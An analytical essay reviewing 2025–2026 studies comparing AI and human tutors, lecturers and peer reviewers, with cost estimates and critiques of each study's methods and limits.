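*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors. The researchers work at Handshake AI, part of a company that runs a careers platform for students. In summer 2026 they recruited 2,383 people to practise for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Each person took a 27-question test and then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a live video call, or watching unrelated videos. Everyone then took a second test with new questions. After adjustment for first-test scores, students with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or about one and a half to two extra correct answers. They gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more.

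Northcutt and colleagues call the two kinds of tutoring equivalent because this interval lies within 4.09 points of zero. That margin is generous, at two thirds of the benefit of having an AI tutor. The interval is consistent with human tutors being better by about a third of that benefit. The researchers could not establish equivalence on verbal questions alone. Their test also had only 1.59 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information behind the margin of error), which suggests that the results for human tutoring come from very few tutors.

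These doubts matter less given the difference in cost. The cheapest AI tutor used 6.7 cents of computing per session, while the researchers priced an hour with a human tutor at $75. Even if the human were a third better, few buyers would pay a thousand times as much. Software this cheap threatens people who coach students for standard tests. Universities are a different market because few of them pay for an hour of private tutoring per student.

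Several small trials in surgical training have compared AI tutors with human experts. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four studies with 268 participants and found that trainees taught by AI scored 0.20 points higher on a standard rating of surgical skill. The review rated the certainty of this result as low, and the confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.39. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* covers three trials with 281 medical students. In one, students performed better with the AI tutor than with the human, and another found no significant difference. Not all of these tutors were LLMs, and the students practised narrow skills on simulators, where a computer can measure much of the performance directly.

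Lectures should be easier to replace than tutors, because most of a lecture involves no interaction. *Comparing human-made and AI-generated teaching videos* (Netland, von Dzengelevski and colleagues, 2025) compared four three-minute videos from an operations management course at ETH Zurich with AI-made versions. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the scripts, image generators illustrated them, and another program turned a photograph of each teacher into a talking avatar. In July 2023, 447 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each watched two human-made and two AI-made videos, with the topics randomly assigned to each version. They rated the human-made videos slightly higher, but their exam results did not differ significantly between the two versions.

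Each original video took the staff about 3 hours to script, 1 hour to record and 12 to 24 hours to produce. The AI versions took 3 to 4 hours on average and never more than 8, including checks by the teaching staff. At those rates, the course's 45 videos would take about 135 to 180 hours with AI instead of 720 to 1,260. But most of the difference is editing time, which a university saves only once because it can show the same video every year.

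The trial's participants were paid to watch a few short clips, so its results may not apply to students taking a semester-long course. Finding no significant difference also does not prove that there is none. The tools were primitive by today's standards, and when the team asked for pictures of "operations", the image generators returned photographs of surgery. *Video Lectures With AI-Generated Instructors* likewise found that students engaged less with AI instructors but performed equally well. Patterson used personalized AI-made videos for most of the teaching in two runs of a large online undergraduate course, but asked students which formats they preferred, which does not show how much they learned. No randomized trial reviewed here covers a whole course taught largely by AI, although a few universities have offered such courses.

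Universities could replace lecturers with cheaper recorded lectures before LLMs existed. Chirikov and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 325 engineering students at three Russian universities to in-person, blended or fully online versions of two courses, and found similar exam results for all three versions. The fully online version cut instructor spending per student by about 80%, because many universities could share the same recordings.

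### AI added to private study and taught courses

Most of the recent trials concern AI tutors that students consult while they study, because a recorded lecture cannot answer questions. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested such a tutor without any teachers in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*. In a Berlin laboratory, 334 university students had 25 minutes to study a few pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another also had a GPT-4-based tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading. Everyone then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor, and earned 25 euro cents per correct answer.

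Overall, students with the tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than those with the text alone. Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD above the text-only group, while those who had to read first scored 0.13 SD above it, which could easily be chance. Fischer and colleagues had expected students to learn more if they had to read first, but the difference between the two AI groups is also uncertain (*P* = 0.066). In this experiment, AI improved half an hour of solitary reading and did not replace a person. The conditions were unusual because students could not take notes or highlight the text, so those who normally learn by annotating may have done worse with the text alone than they would at home.

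In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) tested an AI assistant in a third-year econometrics course at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile. Gallegos built it in ChatGPT from ten semesters of notes, problem sets, exams and solutions. Lectures and TA sessions went on as usual, and every student could use the assistant, so the two experiments varied only the emails sent to students. Before the midterm, a random third of 303 students got three emails encouraging them to try the assistant. The share who reported using it rose by 11 percentage points, but exam scores did not improve. Before the final, about half of 289 students got three emails explaining how to learn with it by asking for step-by-step reasoning, requesting practice questions and checking the answers. These students scored 0.21 SD higher on the final, and the share with a passing grade rose by 12 percentage points.

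A gain of 0.21 SD is remarkably large for three emails that cost almost nothing. The messages raised the share of students who used the assistant like a tutor by only 10 percentage points. If the whole gain came from those students, they would have improved by an average of about 2.1 SD (0.21 ÷ 0.10), which is hard to believe. Gallegos's advice may also have helped students who already used the assistant well, or who took the prompts to other chatbots, but the true effect is still probably smaller than 0.21 SD. About a quarter of enrolled students are also missing from the analysis of the final exam, although Gallegos found that they were not concentrated in either group.

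*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 with 7,200 students and 42 instructors in statistics, machine learning, forecasting and other applied quantitative subjects. Each instructor proposed an AI tool for their own class. The tool had to do more than let students use ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned classes to use their tools immediately or wait at least a term. The instructors came up with 33 types of use. In 19 classes, AI coaches questioned students instead of just answering them. In 18, AI tutors offered practice and exam preparation, and in 8 classes, students interviewed AI characters from a business case.

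Li and colleagues measured learning with proctored in-person exams, in which students could not use AI. They compared each class with earlier classes that the same instructor had taught in the same course:

effect = (AI classes now − the same courses earlier) − (waiting classes now − the same courses earlier)

The trial estimated the effect of AI by subtracting the rise in average exam scores in the waiting classes from the rise in the AI classes. Using individual students' scores, the effect was 0.32 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Using class averages, it was 0.26 SD. The class figure may be more reliable, because the student-level data leave out students in AI classes who refused to share their scores.

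The researchers found no detectable change in engagement (−0.07 SD) or in satisfaction on course evaluations (−0.11 SD). The intervals extend down to −0.35 and −0.31 SD, so a moderate decline in either is possible. In a survey that asked students directly about the AI, 16 times as many said it had improved the course as said it had made it worse, but only 2,019 of 4,898 students responded.

The headline figure calls for some caution. The researchers dropped ten class-terms (one class in one term) from the learning analysis because students could have used AI in the exams. This was sensible, but they made the rule after the trial began. The instructors had also agreed to redesign part of a course, with workshops and technical support. Instructors who had just built a new tool may have taught with more energy than usual, and this kind of trial cannot separate the effect of their enthusiasm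 from the effect of the software.

Every class kept its instructor, so the trial tested AI as a supplement to human teaching. The trial also created work for instructors, who had to write the AI's instructions, test its answers and correct it when it gave too much away. One instructor dropped the plan because there was not enough time to make the answers accurate.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result at the University of Maryland. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the provost asked for the study before offering the university's own AI assistant to all 40,000 students. In fall 2025 the researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses, which had 2,379 students in all. Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with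 the assistant than in other sections of the same course, and participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments was 0.90 SD lower.

A conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, also estimates that grades were 0.29 SD lower across all courses, including those that the researchers could match only with a similar course. This estimate meets only the loose standard of *P* < 0.10. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university than for other students. The results suggest that adding a chatbot to a course can fail to improve grades or even lower them. They don't compare AI with human teaching, because Maryland also kept its instructors.

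### Why Li and Liu found opposite effects

Chance may explain some of the gap, because Li's interval begins just above zero and Liu's full-sample estimate is weak. But the trials also differed in the tool, how students used it, and what the researchers measured.

Hardly anyone at Maryland used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened it, and that about 40% of those had a single session. Bartanen, an education professor, thinks such low use makes a large effect on grades implausible. A simple calculation supports this. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, then

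effect on users = average effect ÷ share who used it = −0.29 ÷ 0.15 ≈ −1.9 SD

The estimate implies that using a chatbot a few times lowered an average student to about the 3rd percentile. That effect is implausibly large, so either something else lowered the grades or the estimate is partly due to chance.

Some instructors mark more strictly than others, and randomly assigning 30 of them does not guarantee an even split. If average grades varied between instructors by 0.4 SD for reasons unrelated to AI, two groups of 15 would differ by at least 0.15 SD by chance about a third of the time. Li and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing each instructor's classes with that instructor's earlier ones, although a change in exam difficulty between terms could still distort the result.

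The assistant could also have affected students who never opened it, though both of the following explanations are conjecture. An instructor who announces an official AI tool may seem to approve of AI in general, and students may then let ChatGPT do their assignments. Instructors may also have set fewer online activities because they expected the assistant to help.

Li and Liu could find opposite effects even if their students learned the same amount, because they measured different outcomes. Li used exam scores, whereas Liu used final course grades, which usually combine exams with coursework and participation. For example, online quizzes and discussions might count for 20% of the final grade, and the SD of final grades might be 10 points. A group that earned 80% of the marks for these activities instead of 95% would then have final grades 3 points (0.3 SD) lower, even with the same exam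 results. Participation fell sharply at Maryland, so lost marks for participation could explain much of the lower grades. Proctored exam scores from the same courses would show whether students had also learned less.

Li and colleagues favour the design of the tools as the explanation. Most instructors in their study made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. Maryland's assistant, which ran on GPT-4o and searched the course materials, answered directly unless the instructor switched it to a tutoring mode, and only two instructors had that mode on at the end of term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

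Other trials partly support this explanation. In Chile, encouraging students to use an assistant did not improve their scores, while advice on how to learn with it apparently helped. Fischer and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 later did worse in an exam they took without it. The harm disappeared when the researchers instructed the system to guide students instead of giving answers. But the Berlin students did best when they could ask the tutor anything from the start, which suggests that restrictions do not always help.

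Li and colleagues also argue that AI works when instructors design it themselves and fails when a university imposes a standard tool. Their trial did not test this, because no class was randomly assigned a standard tool, and it was too small to show which designs worked best. Maryland's instructors also had some control, since they chose the course materials and could change the mode. A direct test would compare classes using a tool their instructors had built with classes using the university's standard assistant, with the same proctored exam for both.

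Students in both trials seem to have asked people for less help once they had AI. About a quarter of Li's instructors noticed changes in how students used human support, and one said fewer students sent emails about logistics or came to office hours. At Maryland, students who used the assistant were more likely than classmates who did not to say they had asked their instructor fewer questions. These are impressions and survey answers, not counts of paid hours. If the pattern is real, a department could cut the hours TAs spend answering questions, but it might have to pay for some of the hours instructors spend building and checking the tools.

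### Weekly tutorials with four students

AI also affects teaching when the university doesn't provide it, because students can use it to do their homework. John Duchi, Will Hartog and Dennis Sun, statisticians at Stanford, responded by adding more human contact. Their paper *What's Old Is New* (2026) describes an experiment with tutorials modelled on those at Oxford and Cambridge, in an introductory probability course in spring 2026.

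Students in the tutorial group did six homework problems a week, as usual, but nobody marked them. Instead, the students met a TA or the professor in groups of four for 50 minutes. Each student solved a new variant of a homework problem at the board without notes. For example, if the homework asked for the chance of a flush in poker, a student might have to work out the chance that two partners in bridge hold at least ten cards of one suit. Students found out which problem they would get only when their turn came. Tutors gave 0, 1 or 2 points for preparation and effort, so a student who had done the homework but got stuck could still earn full marks. A student who had copied the answers from an LLM would probably struggle in front of three classmates within days.

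Duchi and colleagues randomly assigned students to receive tutorials or not, within groups that had the same score on a first-day test. Students without tutorials handed in homework for marking and could attend a weekly 50-minute class in which a TA worked through problems. Both groups went to the same lectures and sat the same exams. On the final exam, students with tutorials scored 11.4 percentage points higher (standard error 3.66). Before adjustment for the first-day test, the averages on the final were 59.5% with tutorials and 50.0% without, a gap of 9.5 points. On the midterm, students with tutorials scored 14.9 points higher.

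The standard error implies that final scores had an SD of about 15 points among students with the same first-day score, so the effect is roughly 0.8 of that SD. Scores presumably varied more across the whole class, so the effect would be smaller as a fraction of the class-wide SD. It is still large for a change that did not alter the lectures or homework problems.

The sample was small, however. Only 66 of the 80 enrolled students agreed to share their data, and 64 of them took the final. They all had the same professor at a wealthy private university. Students in the comparison group did not have to attend the TA's class, so some spent less time on the subject. The tutorials also combined practice on unseen problems, a small group, speaking at the board and marks for effort, any of which could have produced the gain. A better comparison would make the ordinary classes compulsory and use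 the same unseen problems in them. Duchi and colleagues are running a larger study across several subjects.

Human tutors led the sessions, but the trial did not compare them with AI. It also does not show that AI has made tutorials more useful, since tutorials might have raised scores just as much before LLMs existed. Duchi and colleagues suspect that students now learn less from ordinary homework because an LLM can do it for them, which would make tutorials look better by comparison. Testing this would require students without access to AI, who are now difficult to find.

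### How many tutors a large course needs

A course with 400 students would need 100 of these tutorials a week. At Stanford each TA had a ten-hour weekly appointment and led four tutorials, so the course would need 25 TAs:

400 students ÷ 4 per tutorial = 100 tutorials

100 tutorials ÷ 4 per TA = 25 TAs

The tutorials themselves take about 83 hours a week. The university would pay for 250 hours, because TAs also have to prepare and do other work for the course. On the other hand, they no longer have to mark homework, and students need fewer office hours because they can ask questions in the tutorial. The number of extra TAs therefore depends on how many the university already employs. Duchi and colleagues measure this by the number of students for each hour of TA time that the university pays for in a week:

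| Students per weekly TA-hour | Example | TA-hours now, for 400 students | Ten-hour TAs now | Extra TAs to reach 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Stanford, best-staffed courses | 267 | 27 | 0 |
| 2.0 | Stanford, other courses | 200 | 20 | 5 |
| 3.0 | Michigan, UT Austin, UCLA | 133 | 13 | 12 |
| 4.0 | UC San Diego | 100 | 10 | 15 |

Stanford could introduce tutorials with roughly the staff it has. A large public university would need about twice as many TAs as it has now, or more. At the US median pay for teaching assistants, about $21.60 an hour for full-time work, all 25 TAs would cost around $54,000 over a ten-week course, or $135 per student, before benefits and tuition waivers. The extra 12 at a university such as Michigan would cost about half of that. The universities that would need to hire the most TAs currently spend the least on TA time per student.

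The estimate depends on how many tutorials one person can lead. Duchi and colleagues say a TA with a 20-hour appointment could technically hold 15 a week, though they doubt this is desirable. Seven such TAs could cover the 400 students in 140 paid hours a week, only slightly more than Michigan or UCLA already pays for. But a TA who hears 60 students solve similar problems every week may not teach the last ones as well as the first. The Stanford trial provides no evidence on this because its TAs led only four tutorials each.

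Homework used to give students practice and show markers what they understood. Software can now mark 400 problem sets for almost nothing, but if an LLM also wrote many of them, the marks are weak evidence of what the students understand. Someone then has to watch students solve a problem they have not seen before, which could raise the demand for teachers. Acemoglu and Restrepo would call this reinstatement. One tutor can hear only four students in 50 minutes, so cost disease applies to tutorials more strongly than to lectures. For doctoral students, leading a tutorial may be better training than marking, because they hear directly where a beginner's reasoning goes wrong.

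A university has cheaper options, though. It could base the whole grade on a proctored exam, with one invigilator for a hundred students. That would restore the value of the grade, but students would lose the weekly deadline that makes them practise. Senior undergraduates could also lead tutorials, as some already do at Stanford. People would still do the teaching, but the work would not support any doctoral students.

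AI might eventually run the tutorials too. A voice-based system could give every student a new variant and ask follow-up questions, while one member of staff checked that nobody used another device. The results of Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the AI's explanations would often be good enough. It is unknown whether students would prepare as carefully for a machine as for a tutor and three classmates. A trial could test this by assigning some groups to a person and others to an AI, with the same problems and compulsory attendance for both. If the exam results were equal, a university would need people mainly to supervise the room, and most of the 25 posts would disappear.

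## Experiments comparing AI and human peer reviews

Peer review has no equivalent of the exam scores that trials of AI in teaching can compare, so researchers have used other measures. They have planted errors in papers and counted how many a reviewer finds, checked reviews against the manuscript, or asked authors, editors and other AI models which review they prefer. These measures can give different results, because a reviewer who is good at finding errors may be poor at judging a paper's importance. In the largest experiments so far, people reviewed papers as before, and AI commented on their reviews or added its own.

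### AI feedback on human reviews at ICLR 2025

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. People wrote the reviews. About an hour after a reviewer submitted one, an AI system could send the reviewer private suggestions. The suggestions addressed vague criticism, questions that the submitted paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. They did not include new criticisms of the paper, and reviewers could ignore them.

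Five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, an LLM from 2024, worked on each set of suggestions. Two drafted suggestions independently, a third merged the lists, a fourth removed mistakes and nitpicking, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. Automated tests then blocked bad feedback, such as comments that only repeated the review. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review.

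The researchers split the papers at random into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews were selected for feedback. Of the 22,467 selected reviews, 18,946 received it. Most of the others did not need any, according to the system. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group, so the feedback prompted roughly 3,260 revisions:

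18,946 × (0.266 − 0.094) ≈ 3,260

Reviewers adopted fewer than one in five of the suggestions. Reviews selected to receive feedback grew by an average of 14 words more than those in the control group. Reviewers who revised after feedback added about 80 words, but they may have been more diligent to begin with.

Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample included only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't cover reviewers who adopted fewer. The revised reviews were also longer, which may have helped. Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which length strongly biased people's ratings of reviews.

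Authors wrote 6% longer replies to the selected reviewers, who wrote 5.5% longer answers back. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, but it is also more work for both sides. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none. This difference is not statistically significant, but the group sizes imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so a modest rise is possible. Acceptance rates are a poor measure of review quality because better reviews could change which papers a conference accepts without changing how many.

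This was augmentation, and it saved no labour. ICLR needed as many reviewers as before, and some of them spent extra time on revisions.

### An additional AI review at AAAI-26

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that wrote whole reviews for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26). The AI reviews were clearly labelled, contained no scores or recommendations, and did not replace any human reviewers. The conference recruited more than 28,000 committee members to handle its submissions, nearly three times as many as the year before.

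The system first converted each PDF into text with readable formulas and tables. It then examined the paper in five stages, each of which could draw on the results of the earlier ones:

- **Story:** whether the paper defines its problem well.
- **Presentation:** whether the paper is clear and readable.
- **Evaluations:** whether the experiments are sufficient. The LLM could run Python code to check them.
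- **Correctness:** whether the mathematics and algorithms are right, again with Python.
- **Significance:** what the paper adds to earlier work. The LLM could search the web for published research.

The LLM then wrote a draft review, checked it for unsupported claims and omissions, and revised it. Another automated check flagged possible problems, such as a review that revealed who the authors were, and a person inspected these cases. The organisers also read the output for the first 30% of papers before they let the system finish.

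The computing cost less than $1 per paper, or under $23,000 in total, which OpenAI covered by donating access to its models. Two human reviews of every paper would take far more resources. At six hours per review, the assumption in Aczel and colleagues' estimate, the time adds up to

22,977 papers × 2 reviews × 6 hours ≈ 276,000 hours

This is about 156 years of full-time work, worth about $19 million at Aczel and colleagues' American hourly rate. AAAI kept its human reviewers, so nobody saved this money. People also had to read the AI reviews. If two reviewers and one senior committee member each spent ten minutes on every AI review, the reading would have taken about 11,500 hours in total. At the same hourly rate, that time would be worth more than 30 times the computing bill.

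Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors, reviewers and senior committee members, and received 5,834 responses about individual reviews. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantages in finding technical errors (+0.67) and raising points the respondent had not considered (+0.61). They scored worse for overemphasising minor issues (a difference of 0.38), containing technical errors of their own (0.22) and including wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

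About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, and 20% did not. But only 13.8% of reviewers and senior committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Nearly half (46.6%) thought it had raised concerns that a person would have had trouble catching, and 49.4% thought it had missed something a person would probably have caught. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and importance badly.

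The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Respondents also knew which review came from AI. Authors rated the AI reviews more favourably than committee members did, perhaps because an AI review came without a score that could lead to their paper's rejection. A fairer comparison would remove the scores from the human reviews and hide whether a human or AI wrote each review.

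### Planted errors

Biswas and colleagues also tested whether the system could find errors inserted into papers. They used an LLM to alter published papers so that each version had one new flaw, and another LLM judged whether the system's review identified it. As a baseline, they asked the system's underlying model to review each paper with a single prompt.

| Type of error | Number planted | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
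|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The extra stages helped with every type of error. The system was weakest on significance, which survey respondents also complained about most. The stage devoted to significance found 53% of these flaws, but the system left some of them out of the final review because it gave them too little weight.

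Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to leading LLMs and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Seven errors were missed by every system. All seven were omissions, which Litvak made by deleting information and which a reviewer can notice only by knowing what the paper should have contained.

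Human reviewers also miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial at a general medical journal in which 221 reviewers found an average of two of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none. This 25% success rate is not directly comparable with the AI results because the papers and errors were different. Litvak also did not count false alarms, and a system that criticises every sentence will find most errors. Still, AI seems a cheap way to catch mistakes that two or three busy reviewers would overlook.

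### AI reviews against paid experts

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, tested whether AI could fully replace the expert reviewer. Their human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that comments on academics' drafts before they are submitted to a journal. Specialists choose the reviewers, who are well paid and must read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive advice. In a follow-up survey, 88% of 74 authors rated their review as high or very high quality. Most journals would struggle to get reviews this good from unpaid volunteers.

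The study included all 124 eligible manuscripts from 2019 to 2026. Ten had two human reviews, which made 134 pairs of human and AI reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the "matched" condition it received the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the "tuned" condition it had a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

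GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared the reviews without being told who had written them. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. It also compared the reviews in up to seven areas, such as methods and communication, and scored them from 0 to 10.

GPT-5.5 preferred the matched AI review to the human review overall in every pair, according to Turner's *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026). It preferred the tuned AI review in 132 of 134 pairs, and its choice in the other two depended on the order of the reviews, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026).

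*人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives more detail. The tuned AI reviews scored 8.7 on average and the human reviews 6.0. The AI won at least 92% of comparisons in every area. It led by an especially large margin on sources, scoring 9.55 to the experts' 4.73. Without web access it won only 62% of comparisons on sources, so much of this lead came from searching, which a human reviewer with more time could also do.

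Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs, also without knowing who had written each review, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. 新智元 notes that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with one another (80%). The 87% adds no new evidence, because GPT-5.5 practically always chose the AI review and the figure is therefore the same 26 out of 30. The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could tell which review looked more useful but not always which was right.

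King and Worthington therefore checked the matched AI reviews and the human reviews against the manuscripts. They split each review into claims and had an LLM search the manuscript for evidence that contradicted each one. For example, a reviewer might complain that a paper had no robustness checks when section 5 described them.

| | Claim checks | Judged wrong | Error rate | Reviews with at least one error |
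|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 956 | 152 | 15.9% | 64.2% |
| AI (matched) | 1,039 | 57 | 5.5% | 37.1% |

People rechecked 90 of the LLM's verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the LLM had wrongly counted an error against Claude. The LLM also caught all 258 false statements that the researchers had planted as a test. The tuned AI reviews cited 651 papers with a standard identifier, and all of them existed. These results are strong evidence that AI now misreads social-science manuscripts less often than experts do. But the audit counted a bad suggestion, such as a request for a pointless experiment, as an error only if it misdescribed the paper.

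The study has other limits. The rapidPeer reviewers' job was to help authors revise, not to decide whether a journal should publish the paper. King and Worthington did not measure whether the AI's advice led to better papers. The manuscripts were anonymous, so the AI could not favour famous universities. King's institute created rapidPeer, which is a conflict of interest, although the result does not make the service's reviewers look good.

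King and Worthington suggest several ways for journals to respond. In one, as Turner describes it, a journal would publish an official review prompt, which authors would use to improve their papers before submission. They would then submit the final AI review with a letter about any points they still disputed. The editor would get a second AI review using a private prompt, ask human experts about difficult cases, and make the decision.

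This would shift work from reviewers to editors. Suppose journals sent only one manuscript in ten to human reviewers, and editors spent an extra hour on every manuscript. In Aczel and colleagues' model for 2020, reviewing time would fall from 130 million hours to 13 million, and editors would work about 8.6 million more hours. Few people would lose pay, but doctoral students would get less practice in reviewing. Yiqing Xu, a political scientist at Stanford, prefers a smaller change. According to 字母榜's *陶哲轩尴尬了，哈佛研究显示AI审稿比专家强* (2026), Xu thinks experts should still take part but no longer need to write 1,500-word reviews themselves.

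### Whether AI judges favour AI reviews

The most obvious objection to King and Worthington's results is that one LLM may favor another's writing. They anticipated this and ran many checks. 新智元 describes most of them, and Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes the one in which GPT-5.5 could read the manuscript.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
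|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 likes AI style | Claude rewrote all 134 human reviews in AI style, with the same arguments | No human review won; their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87 |
| GPT-5.5 likes long reviews | Only the 44 pairs of similar length | AI won all 44 |
| GPT-5.5 had not seen the paper | It received the full manuscript | AI won at least 132 of 134 |
| Weak human reviewers lowered the average | Human reviews in the top 40%, in the 28 closest pairs | No human review won |
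| Claude had seen the published papers in training | Older and newer manuscripts compared, without web access | AI scored 8.2 for papers up to 2022 and 8.1 for 2025–26 |
| GPT-5.5 is an unusual judge | Claude and GPT swapped roles in 416 comparisons | AI won over 90% whichever model judged |

These checks make it unlikely that style or length explains the result. They do less to rule out the possibility that Claude and GPT favour the same content in a review, such as a comment on every figure, because rewriting a human review does not add the comments it lacks. The human reviews scored only 2.95 on figures and tables, partly because many did not mention the figures at all. An expert who sees a fatal flaw in the method may reasonably not comment on how the charts look.

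There is some evidence that AI reviewers share tastes. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI systems review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Different AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another, but only 0.15 with human scores (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). If two models agree with each other much more than with people, a second model is a poor substitute for a human judge.

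The best evidence against this objection is that the former editors also preferred the AI reviews. But the sociologist Hendrik Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports criticism that these editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. He adds that nearly all the papers were quantitative, and that an LLM drew up the areas in which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews. The last point matters little for the main result, which came from a separate overall ranking. Erz also praises many of King and Worthington's checks and thinks LLMs are excellent at reviewing papers. A stronger test would have specialists read each manuscript before comparing its reviews.

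### Studies with mixed or contrary results

Other comparisons have favoured human reviewers or produced mixed results. King and Worthington cite a 2026 study of 119 articles in the medical journal BMJ Open, in which Rajakumar and colleagues found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study by Zancanaro and colleagues, in which two editors at a cardiology journal compared reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews came from AI. On five of the seven criteria, the editors gave the AI reviews, which came from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, better ratings than the human ones.

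Authors also disagree about whether AI or human reviews are better. *Is AI review better than human review?*, by the computational biologist Heng Li (2026), summarises a study by Lemberger and colleagues in EMBO Reports, in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. At AAAI-26, authors preferred the AI reviews on most criteria. The difference may be due to the field, since AI conference papers often contain code and formulas that an LLM can check, whereas a biologist may want to know whether an experiment would work in the laboratory. The AAAI system also reviewed each paper in several stages, and a simpler prompt found far fewer of the planted errors.

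Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms in reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human reviewer, by 60.0% to 48.2%, on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported. GPT-5.2's full reviews were as good as or better than the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers, according to the project's page at Carnegie Mellon University. This is impressive because the comparison was with the best of several human reviewers.

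But GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were correct less often than those of human reviewers, which seems to contradict King and Worthington's error rates. The two studies used different models, covered different fields and counted different kinds of errors. The scientists in Kim's study could reject a criticism as scientifically mistaken even if it described the paper accurately. King and Worthington's audit would not have counted such a criticism as an error. An AI reviewer could therefore describe a paper more accurately than a human reviewer but be worse at identifying its flaws.

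### Similar reviews and compulsory replies

Most of these experiments judge one review at a time, while journals and conferences rely on several. A second reviewer is useful only for noticing something the first one missed. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw. Three who read independently will find it with probability

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Three reviewers who always notice the same things will find it only 50% of the time.

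Baumann and colleagues tested whether AI reviews of the same paper are more alike than human ones. They used a language model to turn each review into a list of numbers representing its content and wording, then averaged the similarity between all pairs of reviews of each paper. For ICLR papers, the average similarity was 0.811 among human reviews and 0.882 among AI reviews. The gap widened, relative to the normal variation between papers, when they compared only weaknesses and questions, so standard summaries alone do not explain it.

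AI reviews also resembled one another across different papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. A detector classified about a fifth of the real reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, and the difference in similarity between those and the rest was much smaller (0.486 for AI reviews and 0.467 for the rest). People prompt their chatbots in different ways, and some of the other reviews probably contained AI text too, which may explain the smaller difference.

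A conference could use several different models. When Litvak pooled the errors found by every system, the total was 93, compared with 71 for the best single system. This suggests that models do not all miss the same errors, at least when the errors are planted. Pooling also combines their false alarms, which someone has to sort through. Models could still share a bias toward fashionable topics or familiar methods, which planted errors would not reveal.

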